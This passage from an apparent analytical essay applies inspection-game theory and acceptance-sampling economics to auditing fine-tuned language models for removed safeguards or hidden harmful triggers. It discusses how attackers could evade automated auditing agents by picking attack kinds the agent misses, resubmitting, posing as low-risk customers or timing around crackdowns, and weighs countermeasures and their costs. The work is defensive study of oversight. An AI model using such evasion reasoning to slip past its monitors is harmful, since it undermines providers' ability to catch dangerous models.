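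The difference matters for any average detection rate. Suppose an auditing agent catches half of the kinds of attack 90% of the time and the other half 22% of the time. If customers chose attacks at random, the agent would catch 56% of them. An attacker who knows the agent's weaknesses would be caught 22% of the time, and measuring the average more precisely would not reveal that figure. The 56.2% that Egler and colleagues measured is also an average over attacks with different detection rates. They conclude that attackers "can still frequently evade the detector".

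### What customers want

A careless customer weakens a model's safeguards by accident and would usually like to know about it. Ordinary statistics work well in this case because the customer's data don't depend on the inspection plan. Penalties achieve little, but a clear explanation of the fault may be enough for the customer to fix it.

Other customers want looser limits. A company that sells a role-playing chatbot, for instance, may find refusals bad for business and resubmit slightly different versions until one passes. It has a paid account and a reputation to lose, so a credible risk of detection should discourage it. A formal exemption for legitimate uses would also give it less reason to try.

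An attacker wants the harmful model itself, may need it only briefly, and may have nothing to lose but a new account.

A failed test rarely shows which kind of customer the provider is dealing with, since any of them could submit a model with a harmful-response rate of 12%. The provider should therefore treat the customer as careless at first, and impose penalties only when there is evidence of intent, such as disguised training data.

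### When inspection deters an attacker

The simplest inspection game has one decision on each side. The provider inspects a model with probability q, and an inspection detects a harmful model with probability s. The attacker gains g if the model gets through and loses b if the provider catches it. The provider catches the attacker with probability qs, so the attacker's average payoff is

(1 − qs)g − qsb = g − qs(g + b)

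If honest use is worth nothing to the attacker, an attack pays only when this is above zero. Inspection therefore deters the attacker when

q ≥ g / (s(g + b))

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the same inspection rate for a general game between an inspector and a person who may break the law.

Even inspecting every model (q = 1) fails to deter the attacker if g/(g + b) is greater than s. At a detection rate of 56.2%, inspection can deter only if the attacker's loss is at least 78% of the gain. The table shows the share of models that the provider must inspect to deter the attacker, first at that rate and then at the 22% rate from the earlier example.

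| Attacker's loss if caught | Share to inspect, 56.2% detection | Share to inspect, 22% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gain | Full inspection doesn't deter | Full inspection doesn't deter |
| Equal to the gain | 89% | Full inspection doesn't deter |
| 4 times the gain | 36% | 91% |
| 9 times the gain | 18% | 45% |
| 99 times the gain | 1.8% | 4.5% |

An attacker caught on a fine-tuning service may lose very little. Microsoft doesn't charge for a training run that its safety test blocks. Even if a provider keeps the fee, an attacker with a disposable account loses little else, and Egler and colleagues paid an average of only $120 per model. If a harmful model is worth $1,000 to the attacker and the loss is $120, g/(g + b) is 89%. An audit with a lower detection rate would still block some harmful models, but it wouldn't deter the attacker from trying.

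False flags weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) includes them by assigning the honest party a loss for each false alarm. If an honest customer loses e from a false flag, which happens with probability f per inspection, the condition becomes q ≥ g/(s(g + b) − fe). When e, b and g are all equal, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 10% raises the required inspection rate from 90% to 98%.

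The formula seems to favor rare inspections with enormous penalties, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows that a firm would push the inspection rate towards zero and the penalty towards infinity if it bore none of the harm from false accusations. The paper therefore caps the penalty. A provider needs a cap too, particularly because most flags are wrong when defective models are rare.

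### Dresher's game and the value of commitment

Real customers can also choose when to act. In Dresher's sequential game, an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The other party plans one violation and can count the inspections.

For example, a provider can audit a customer once in three weeks. The audit catches any violation that week, the customer can tell when it has happened, and the loss from being caught equals the gain from success. If the provider always audits in the same week, the customer will violate in another. The provider's best plan is to audit in week 1 with probability 1/4. If the audit is still unused, the provider audits in week 2 with probability 1/3, and otherwise in week 3 for certain. A customer who violates in week 1 gains on average 3/4 − 1/4, or half the value of a success. Waiting gives the same average gain, so the customer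 can't do better by choosing a different week.

von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends the game to several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material that ends with enough for a bomb. A customer might similarly submit a series of increasingly harmful models. The inspector's best probabilities turn out to depend only on how many periods and inspections remain, so the inspector doesn't need to know about violations it has missed. This holds as long as the penalty is proportional to the reward for each violation. If catching a violation only ends the game, with no further penalty, the best plan is to choose the inspection periods completely at random. A provider whose only sanction is to close an account can therefore use a simple lottery.

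These probabilities work even if the customer knows them, and announcing them can help the provider. Without a commitment, the provider is tempted to skip audits when customers behave well, because the audits find nothing. Customers who expect this will sometimes break the rules. Von Stengel finds that if the provider can bind itself to its audit probabilities, the customer complies for as long as any inspections remain.

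In the three-week example, suppose a violation the provider catches still harms it half as much as one it misses. Commitment then cuts the provider's average loss from 80% to 50% of the loss from a missed violation. The remaining loss arises because the provider uses up its audit before week 3 half the time, and the customer can then violate without risking an audit. A provider should therefore avoid quotas that customers can count and always keep some chance of another audit. It need not tell customers about audits that found nothing.

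A public promise isn't binding if managers can quietly cut the audit budget. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites research in which an organization restores commitment by having a supervisor with separate rewards do the monitoring, although the supervisor may then collude with the people it monitors. It also cites laboratory experiments in which inspectors checked less often when penalties were higher. The equivalent for a provider would be an audit team with a protected budget, whose managers can't use harsher penalties as a reason to audit less.

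### Repeated attempts

An attacker who needs only one harmful model to pass can keep submitting them. If the provider audits every model, each audit catches a harmful model 56.2% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three harmful models passes is 1 − 0.562³, or 82%.

This figure changes when audits repeat the same mistakes. In the example with detection rates of 90% and 22%, an attacker who picks a kind of attack at random and uses it three times gets through at least once 63% of the time. With the same three attempts, an attacker who knows which kinds the agent tends to miss gets through 99% of the time. Repeated attempts are therefore most dangerous when the attacker learns from each one.

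The provider can reduce the 82% to 44% by refusing further jobs after the first confirmed detection, if it can link all three attempts to one person. The attacker then has to succeed on the first attempt. If the attacker submits all three models at once and one detection puts the others on hold, the attacker's chance of success is only 8%, because all three models have to escape detection.

Attackers also learn from each other. Kolokoltsov and colleagues model a large population whose members copy others who seem to be doing better, so successful violations spread. A provider that discovers a new kind of attack should expect others to copy it, and should check new models and recheck older ones for the same pattern.

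### Passing for a low-risk customer

Risk-based inspection gives attackers a reason to look low-risk. The earlier plan for 1,000 audits covered all 500 high-risk models but only 500 of the 9,500 low-risk ones. If an audit detects a harmful model 56.2% of the time, the provider has a 56% chance of catching an attacker in the high-risk group, but only about a 3% chance (500/9,500 × 0.562) of catching the same attacker in the low-risk group.

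With a 3% chance of catching an attacker, deterrence requires a loss about 33 times the gain. If the provider instead spread its 1,000 audits evenly over the fleet, imitation would bring no advantage, but the chance of catching any given attacker would be only 5.6%, and the loss would have to be about 17 times the gain. The provider would also give up most of the benefit of targeting. Moving audits between groups can't solve the problem with this budget.

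Repeated draws help if the model stays in service, but they do little against an attacker who needs it for only one afternoon. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of 20 controls and detects 80% of the faults in those it inspects. The auditor's chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three yearly audits. For the low-risk attacker, 12 monthly draws would raise the chance from 3% to about 30% if audit errors are independent, and to about 27% if the agent always reaches the same verdict on the same model.

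The risk score should rely as far as possible on facts that the provider knows and a customer can't fake, such as which base model the customer used and which tools the derived model can call. A stated purpose or a clean record is much easier to fake.

Announcing where audits will fall can also make sense. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) argues that when police are few, telling drivers where the police are at least stops speeding on those roads. When police are plentiful or fines are high relative to the benefit of speeding, secrecy works better because drivers obey the law everywhere. A provider with 1,000 audits could announce that it will audit every model in the 1,000 most dangerous positions, such as those with the most capable base model and permission to run code. Attackers whose loss if caught is at least 78% of their gain would then avoid these positions,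 while secretly picking models at random from the whole fleet would deter almost none of them. Some would move to less capable models, where they could do less harm.

A provider could also concentrate its audits in short periods. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that random bursts of intense policing can be part of the best strategy, and finds support for this in Belgian traffic data. But crackdowns seem less suited to fine-tuning, because a patient attacker can wait until one ends, which most drivers can't do. This would be less of a problem if the provider later audited models made between crackdowns.

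### What the countermeasures cost

Each countermeasure works by changing one of the quantities in the deterrence condition, and most of them also burden honest customers.

**Random audits** raise q for customers who look safe, but leave fewer audits for customers where defects are more common. The auditor must keep the random draw private even if the policy is public. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a measure of its performance over 12 rounds, while an auditor checks some of them. When the company knows the schedule, it reports honestly in the checked rounds and exaggerates in all the others, so the checks find nothing. When the schedule is random and private, the checks do find exaggeration. If the auditor checks four rounds at random, a company that exaggerates in eight has only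 a 1 in 495 chance that every check falls on an honest round.

Audits must also be hard to recognize. Avenhaus describes ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of the inspectors' cost. The theory recommends a frequency of checks roughly equal to the ratio of fare to fine, but habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors first. A provider should therefore make its test prompts resemble ordinary use, which takes more work than running a public benchmark.

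Whether a provider with a fixed budget should run shorter audits on more models depends on how the detection rate changes with audit length. Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for an inspector who divides effort between two parties. The inspector should concentrate on one party, chosen at random, if each extra unit of effort adds more detection than the one before, and spread the effort if the returns diminish. So if halving the length of an audit more than halves its detection rate, the provider should run full audits on fewer models.

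**Undisclosed thresholds** mainly affect customers who want laxer limits, because they can't train a model to score just within the threshold. An attacker whose model shows no sign of harm on the test doesn't need to know the threshold. Secrecy also disadvantages honest customers, who can't check whether a model is likely to pass before they pay for training. Each verdict reveals a little about the threshold, so a provider that keeps thresholds private also needs to limit resubmissions.

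**Linking accounts** lets the provider treat several attempts as one customer's and makes a ban more severe. The provider must collect and compare data about customers, and some links will be wrong. For example, a consultant who trains models for 20 clients may look like one person with 20 accounts. Large customers are also more likely to have a model falsely flagged. At a 1% false positive rate, a customer with 100 sound models has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, so suspending every linked model after a single unconfirmed flag would punish most large customers.

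**Identity checks** raise b because an attacker can't replace a real identity as easily as an email address. They also delay new customers, and they may shut out students and small developers who lack the documents. A provider could affect fewer customers by requiring checks only for the most capable base models or for downloads. The checks do little against stolen identities or a dishonest employee of a reputable company.

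**Delayed release** stops the attacker from using the model before the provider has finished inspecting it. In one of Avenhaus's models, the violator's gain grows with the time until detection. Suppose that an attacker keeps a share k of the gain even if the provider later catches the model. The deterrence condition becomes

q ≥ g / (s((1 − k)g + b))

When b equals g and the provider audits before release, k is zero and the provider must inspect 89% of models. If the provider instead audits after release, when the attacker has already had half the benefit, even inspecting every model doesn't deter the attacker. The delay before release can be short for most customers, because one of Egler and colleagues' simpler audits took several minutes. Human review of a flagged model will take longer, and a customer who urgently needs to repair a model in service may lose business while waiting.

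**A fresh audit after any failure** reduces the chance of passing by luck. In the earlier example, a defective model with a 10% chance of passing each test had a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If every resubmission after a failure has to pass two independent tests, this chance falls to 14%. A sound model that passes one test 95% of the time would pass both only 90% of the time, so careless customers who have fixed their data would be rejected more often. The provider should test the whole model again, with new prompts and preferably a different method, rather than only check whether the old fault has gone.

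Such escalation has no effect on an attacker who never fails a check. In Burnat and Davidson's simulations, the auditor starts checking every round only after a suspicious result, so a company that behaves well during the scheduled checks never triggers the extra ones. The first sign of trouble has to come from random audits or later monitoring.

**Monitoring in use** addresses hidden triggers more directly, because an attacker usually has to activate the harmful behavior to benefit from it. Egler and colleagues leave it to future work. If monitoring had a 50% chance of catching misuse, independent of the inspection, an attacker in the low-risk group would have a 51% chance of being caught overall, instead of 3%. But monitoring detects misuse only after it has begun, so the attacker keeps some of the gain. The provider also has to read or automatically scan customers' conversations, which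 may include medical or commercial secrets, and it can't monitor a model that a customer has downloaded.

### Secrecy and a customer's right to an explanation

A provider can announce its minimum audit rates, its definition of a defect and the penalties at little risk, while hiding which models it will inspect. Well-chosen audit rates deter customers who know them. Secret rates may deter less because, as *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* points out, people respond to the inspection rate they expect, which may be lower than the true one.

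It has better reasons to hide the test itself. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes inspection as a statistical test whose data the inspected party can manipulate. A customer who has the exact prompts and the agent's instructions and detailed reasoning can manipulate the data more easily, which lowers s for everyone who later copies the approach.

But when a provider blocks a customer's model, the customer needs a reason specific to that model. The flag may be wrong, and the customer can't contest it without seeing the evidence. If the flag is right, a careless customer can't fix a fault they don't know about. Burnat and Davidson note that the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to give reasons when they moderate content. That duty doesn't cover fine-tuned models, but the case for giving reasons is similar.

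A reasonable explanation for blocking a model would include the requirement it failed and one or two of its harmful answers, with the prompts that produced them. The provider can then retire those prompts. It loses a small part of its test, but the customer can check the evidence and repair the model. If the evidence is too dangerous to share, or would reveal how the provider found a hidden trigger, a reviewer who took no part in the original decision should see the full record and be able to overturn the block. The customer should at least learn the category of harm and how to appeal.

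## What inspection costs and when it pays

Any of these checks can cost more than the harm it prevents. In *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, Khan and Duffuaa (2002) divide the costs of quality control into inspecting items, rejecting them, and accepting defective ones. On a fine-tuning service, inspection requires computing and human review. Rejection delays customers and sometimes blocks a sound model. Accepting a defective model exposes the public to any harm it causes.

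### The price of an audit and the price of a mistake

Egler and colleagues paid about $1 for an average audit in which Claude Sonnet 4 could read the training data and question both models, less than 1% of the $120 they paid for an average training job. This audit detected 20.3% of harmful models at a 1% false positive rate. The version with all the tools detected 56.2% and cost more, but they did not report its price. Combining ten of the simple audits detected 50.7% and would cost at least $10 per model. These are 2025 prices, and a newer auditing model could change both the price and the detection rate.

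An audit can cost more than the job it checks. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost under $0.20, so a $1 audit would cost more than five times as much.

Human review can cost as much as the computing. In the earlier example with 100 defective models among 100,000, the agent wrongly flagged 999 sound ones. If a person takes an hour to check each of these flags, at $100 an hour, the reviews cost about $100,000, as much as auditing the whole fleet at $1 per model.

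A wrongly blocked customer loses at least the price of the training job, unless the provider refunds it and takes the loss itself. The customer may also lose sales while waiting for a human review.

The harm from a defective model that passes inspection is the hardest cost to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, considers this cost hard to quantify even for car parts, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. With derived models, much of the harm may fall on people who have never dealt with the provider, so a provider that counts only its own losses will inspect too little.

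### Deming's all-or-nothing rule

In *Fuera de crisis*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming gives a simple rule for a factory that buys parts. The rule assumes that the supplier's process is stable, that inspection is always accurate, and that every defective part the factory lets through will cause a failure.

Applied to models, let π be the defective fraction, c the cost of inspecting one model, and H the cost of passing a defective one. Inspecting a model costs c. Leaving it uninspected costs H with probability π, or πH on average. Inspection is therefore cheaper when

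π > c / H

In a stable process, every model has the same chance of being defective, so inspecting any one of them saves the same average amount, πH − c. If that amount is positive, the provider should inspect every model, and if it is negative, none. Inspecting half of them is never the cheapest choice. (In Deming's version, the factory also has to replace each defective part, but it pays for that whether it finds the defect early or late, so the replacement cost cancels out.)

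Deming describes a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. Replacing a faulty circuit after assembly cost $30, so testing would have paid only if more than 1% of circuits were faulty. The actual rate was 0.015%. The tests wasted almost $18 on a television with 60 circuits, nearly 10% of its manufacturing cost.

The rule led to the opposite conclusion at a New York bank, where checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting an error later cost $500. Checking paid if more than one transaction in 2,000 had an error, and about one in 1,000 did. But Deming notes that a checker may find only half of the errors. Each check then prevents half as much loss, so the break-even rate doubles to one in 1,000 and the bank gains nothing by checking.

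### Allowing for errors in the test

Errors matter even more for audits of models, because the agent also flags sound ones. Let d be the detection rate, f the false positive rate and w the loss from wrongly blocking a customer. Auditing one model then costs c + (1 − π)fw on average and prevents a loss of πdH. Auditing every model costs less than auditing none when

H > (c + (1 − π)fw) / (πd)

Suppose 0.1% of models are defective and each wrong block costs $120. With the $1 audit, d is 20.3% and f is 1%. Auditing the whole fleet then pays if a passed defect costs, on average, more than (1 + 1.20)/(0.001 × 0.203), or about $10,800. For a perfect audit at the same price, the threshold would be $1,000.

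More than half of the $2.20 in that calculation comes from models blocked by mistake, so the provider may gain more from preventing those mistakes than from making the audit cheaper. If a person could check each flag for $50 and always decide correctly, the break-even cost of a missed defect would fall to about $7,400.

The same formula gives the value of a better audit. The audit with all the tools has the same false positive rate but detects 56.2% of harmful models. It is a better buy than the $1 audit at prices up to about $4.90 if a passed defect costs $10,800, and up to about $37 if a passed defect costs $100,000.

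Deming recommends comparing a cheap test with a better one by running both on the same 200 items and adding up the cost of their disagreements. Most of 200 ordinary models would be sound, so the comparison would mainly show how the tests differ in wrongly flagging sound models. To compare how often the tests catch faulty models, the provider would have to include models with planted faults.

### Whether cheap audits make sampling pointless

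Auditing 100,000 models at $1 each costs $100,000, while training them at Egler and colleagues' average price would cost customers $12 million. Designing a sampling plan to save part of that $100,000 hardly seems worthwhile.

Deming had a deeper objection to acceptance sampling, based on a result that Alexander Mood published in 1943. Suppose each of 1,000 models has an independent 1% chance of being defective, and the provider audits 100 of them without error. The other 900 will contain nine defective models on average, whether the sample contained none or five. A provider that already knows the rate therefore learns nothing about the rest of the lot from the sample, and using it to decide which lots to inspect fully is no better than tossing a coin. In Deming's example, a part cost $24 to test and $780 to replace later. Only 2% of parts were defective, below the break-even rate of 3.1%,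 so the factory should have tested none. A standard military sampling plan would have doubled the factory's costs.

This is a strong argument against using samples to accept or reject lots from a stable process with a known defect rate. A fine-tuning service is unlikely to have either. When the defect rate varies from lot to lot, a sample gives information about the rest of the lot. Suppose half of all lots are 0.1% defective and half are 5% defective. If perfect audits of 100 models find no defects, the chance that the lot is 5% defective falls from 50% to less than 1%. If they find any, it rises to 91%. Hald (1978) reports in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes* that the quality of most real lots roughly follows the beta-binomial distribution, which allows for this kind of variation.

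When quality is unpredictable, Deming recommends rules from a 1982 dissertation by Joyce Orsini. If a missed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, the factory inspects everything. If it costs less than 10 times as much, the factory inspects nothing. In between, the factory tests 200 items from each lot and inspects the rest only if it finds a defect. If a missed defect costs $10,000, a provider following these rules would run a $1 audit on every model, but would start with a sample of 200 from each lot for a $100 human review. The rules assume accurate tests, so they are only a rough guide for AI models.

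The provider also needs to know when a process becomes unstable. The engineer Emmanuel Papadakis points out that Deming's rule depends on control charts to keep out batches made while the process was unstable. In several of the factories Papadakis studied, quality never became good enough to stop inspecting every item. Even where the rule calls for no inspection, SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) advises checking enough items to confirm the process is still under control.

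If audits are cheap, the provider can audit every model and chart the results instead of relying on a sample. But to find defects the audits missed, people have to investigate some of the models that passed. If one investigation costs $2,000, investigating all 100,000 models would cost $200 million, while investigating a random sample of 299 passing models would cost about $600,000. If the investigators found no faults in that sample, the provider could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passing models had a fault that investigators can detect.

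When audits cost little, there is therefore less reason to audit only a sample of models and more reason to use sampling for the expensive work of checking the audits. *Measuring sampling plan utility in post-marketing surveillance of medical products* (2023) gives a way to choose the size of that sample. A sampling plan's value is the amount by which the new data should reduce the expected loss from wrong estimates of the defect rates. A budget is large enough when further tests would reduce that loss very little.

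### Four schemes for 100,000 models

The following comparison applies these costs to a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 models, of which 100 are defective. An audit uses all the tools, costs an assumed $5, detects 56.2% of defective models and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. The screen is the standard HEx-PHI test, at an assumed $0.20 per model. In Egler and colleagues' experiments, that test detected 19.4% of harmful models at a 1% false positive rate and 29.4% at 5%. Each wrong block costs $120. The comparison assumes that the screen's errors are independent of the audit's and that a defective model does no harm if the provider catches it.

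A provider that uses only the screen blocks every flagged model, so it chooses the cutoff with 1% false positives. A provider that also audits the flagged models can use the looser cutoff, because it blocks a model only if the audit flags it too. This provider also audits 1,000 random models that passed the screen.

| Scheme | Cost of checking | Sound models blocked | Defective models caught | Total cost if a passed defect costs $1,000 | Total at $10,000 | Total at $100,000 |
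|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | $0 | 0 | 0 | $0.10 million | $1.00 million | $10.00 million |
| Random audits of 1% | $5,000 | 10 | 0.6 | $0.11 million | $1.00 million | $9.95 million |
| Screen alone | $20,000 | 999 | 19 | $0.22 million | $0.95 million | $8.20 million |
| Screen, then audits of flagged and 1,000 random models | $50,000 | 60 | 17 | $0.14 million | $0.89 million | $8.36 million |
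| Audits of all models | $500,000 | 999 | 56 | $0.66 million | $1.06 million | $5.00 million |

If a passed defect costs $1,000, the provider would save money by not inspecting at all. At $10,000, the screen followed by audits is cheapest, and at $100,000, auditing everything is cheapest by a wide margin.

Randomly auditing 1% of models is never the cheapest scheme. Each defective model caught costs about $11,000 in audits and wrongly blocked models, the same as when the provider audits every model. Random audits let the provider estimate the defective fraction, but only if someone confirms the flags, because about 95% of them would be wrong.

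Adding audits to the screen cuts the number of wrong blocks from 999 to 60 and misses only two or three of the defective models the screen alone would catch. Deming describes a factory that used a similar arrangement, in which a $0.10 test cleared 60% of items and a $1.20 test checked the rest. This saved $0.62 per item, about half the cost of using the $1.20 test on everything. But the factory had adjusted the $0.10 test so that it never passed an item the $1.20 test would reject. The model screen passes 71% of the defective models, and only 1,000 of the models that pass get an audit.

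The screen looks weak partly because Egler and colleagues studied only attacks that had passed OpenAI's checks. It would do better in a fleet where most defective models had lost their safeguards by accident. The next table changes one input at a time and gives two thresholds for the cost of a passed defect. Above the lower threshold, the screen with audits beats no inspection, and above the higher one, auditing every model beats the screen with audits.

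| Input changed | Screen with audits beats no inspection above | Auditing every model beats the screen with audits above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,400 | $14,300 |
| An audit costs $1 | $2,000 | $4,800 |
| An audit costs $20 | $8,700 | $50,200 |
| 1% of models are defective | $340 | $1,400 |
| 0.01% of models are defective | $33,800 | $143,000 |
| Audits wrongly flag 4.7% of sound models | $5,000 | $24,900 |
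| A wrong block costs $1,200 | $7,200 | $40,200 |
| The looser screen flags 80% of defective models | $1,300 | $50,600 |

Whether inspection pays depends most on the fraction of models that are defective, and no provider has published that figure. A provider that starts with the screen and audits can use its random audits to estimate how many defective models the screen misses, then decide whether to audit more. This works only if defects are fairly common. Deming calculates that if one item in 5,000 is defective, an inspector has to examine 80,000 items to find about 16 defective ones, and the estimated rate still has a standard error of 25% of its value. He also asks whether the process would stay the same for that long. Near the break-even rate, where inspecting everything costs about as much as inspecting nothing, he would inspect everything because that gathers information fastest.

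The comparison also leaves out deterrence. If some attackers don't try because an audit is likely, these totals understate the value of auditing every model.

### Rare catastrophes

Average costs are a poor guide when the worst outcome is extremely rare and harmful. Suppose a model with a certain fault would cause a disaster costing $1 billion. With the inputs above, auditing every model costs about $6.20 per model, including the cost of wrong blocks, and pays if more than one model in 90 million has the fault. If one expert puts the rate at one in a million and another at one in a billion, the expected harm per model is $1,000 by the first estimate and $1 by the second, so the audits are well worth their cost if the first expert is right but not if the second is.

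Data can't settle the disagreement because, by the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 90 million would take about 270 million models without the fault. In an average, one $1 billion disaster also counts the same as 100,000 losses of $10,000 each. A provider or its insurer can compensate for the small losses as they occur, but may not be able to repair the damage from the disaster.

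Alternatively, the provider can require a minimum probability of detection, as nuclear inspectors do. For instance, it could require a 95% chance of catching any model that has the fault. It then doesn't need to know how common the fault is or put a price on the harm. Khan and Duffuaa describe combining the two approaches by looking for the cheapest plan that meets a required quality level. They also recommend repeated inspection for parts whose failure could be catastrophic.

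The cost of the requirement depends on whether repeated audits make the same mistakes. If each audit had an independent 56.2% chance of detecting the fault, four audits per model would raise the chance to 96%. At $5 per audit, this would cost $2 million for the fleet. If one flag were enough to block a model, the provider would also block about 3.9% of sound models, which would cost about $470,000 more. The total would be about $25 per model, a fifth of the average price of training.

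But a 95% requirement should hold for the attacks that audits are worst at detecting, because an attacker may choose one of those. If audits detect the hardest kind of attack 22% of the time, as in the earlier illustration, the provider needs 13 independent audits per model to meet the requirement. The audits alone would cost $6.5 million, and 12% of sound models would get at least one false flag.

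Even 13 audits may not be enough. If ten of the $1 audits had been independent, at least one would have flagged a harmful model about 90% of the time, with a false positive rate of nearly 10%. Egler and colleagues' final agent, which read all ten assessments, detected only 55.8% of harmful models at a false positive rate of 5%. If the agent can't detect a kind of attack, repeating the audit won't meet the requirement, and the provider has to add a different method.

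The provider can reduce the cost by applying the requirement only where a catastrophe is possible. Suppose only 1,000 of the 100,000 models combine a highly capable base model with tools that could do great damage. Auditing each of these thirteen times would cost $65,000, compared with $6.5 million for the whole fleet. The provider could have people investigate all 1,000 for $2 million, at the assumed price of $2,000 each.

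The provider must also show that its inspection meets the requirement. If it plants the fault in 59 models and detects all of them, it can be 95% confident that the detection rate for faults of that kind is at least 95%. Each model would cost $120 to train and $65 to audit 13 times, so the trial would cost about $11,000. That is little compared with the cost of inspecting the fleet, but the result covers only the kinds of fault that the provider thought to plant.

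Requiring a given detection probability implicitly puts a value on the harm. If audits are independent and each detects a dangerous model 56.2% of the time, a fourth audit raises the chance of detection from 91.6% to 96.3%. It costs about $6.20, including the cost of the extra models it wrongly blocks, so on average it pays for itself only if the expected catastrophic harm is at least $130 per model. If a dangerous model would cause a $1 billion disaster, at least one model in about 7.7 million would have to be dangerous. Someone who believes dangerous models are much rarer than that can object to the requirement for that reason.
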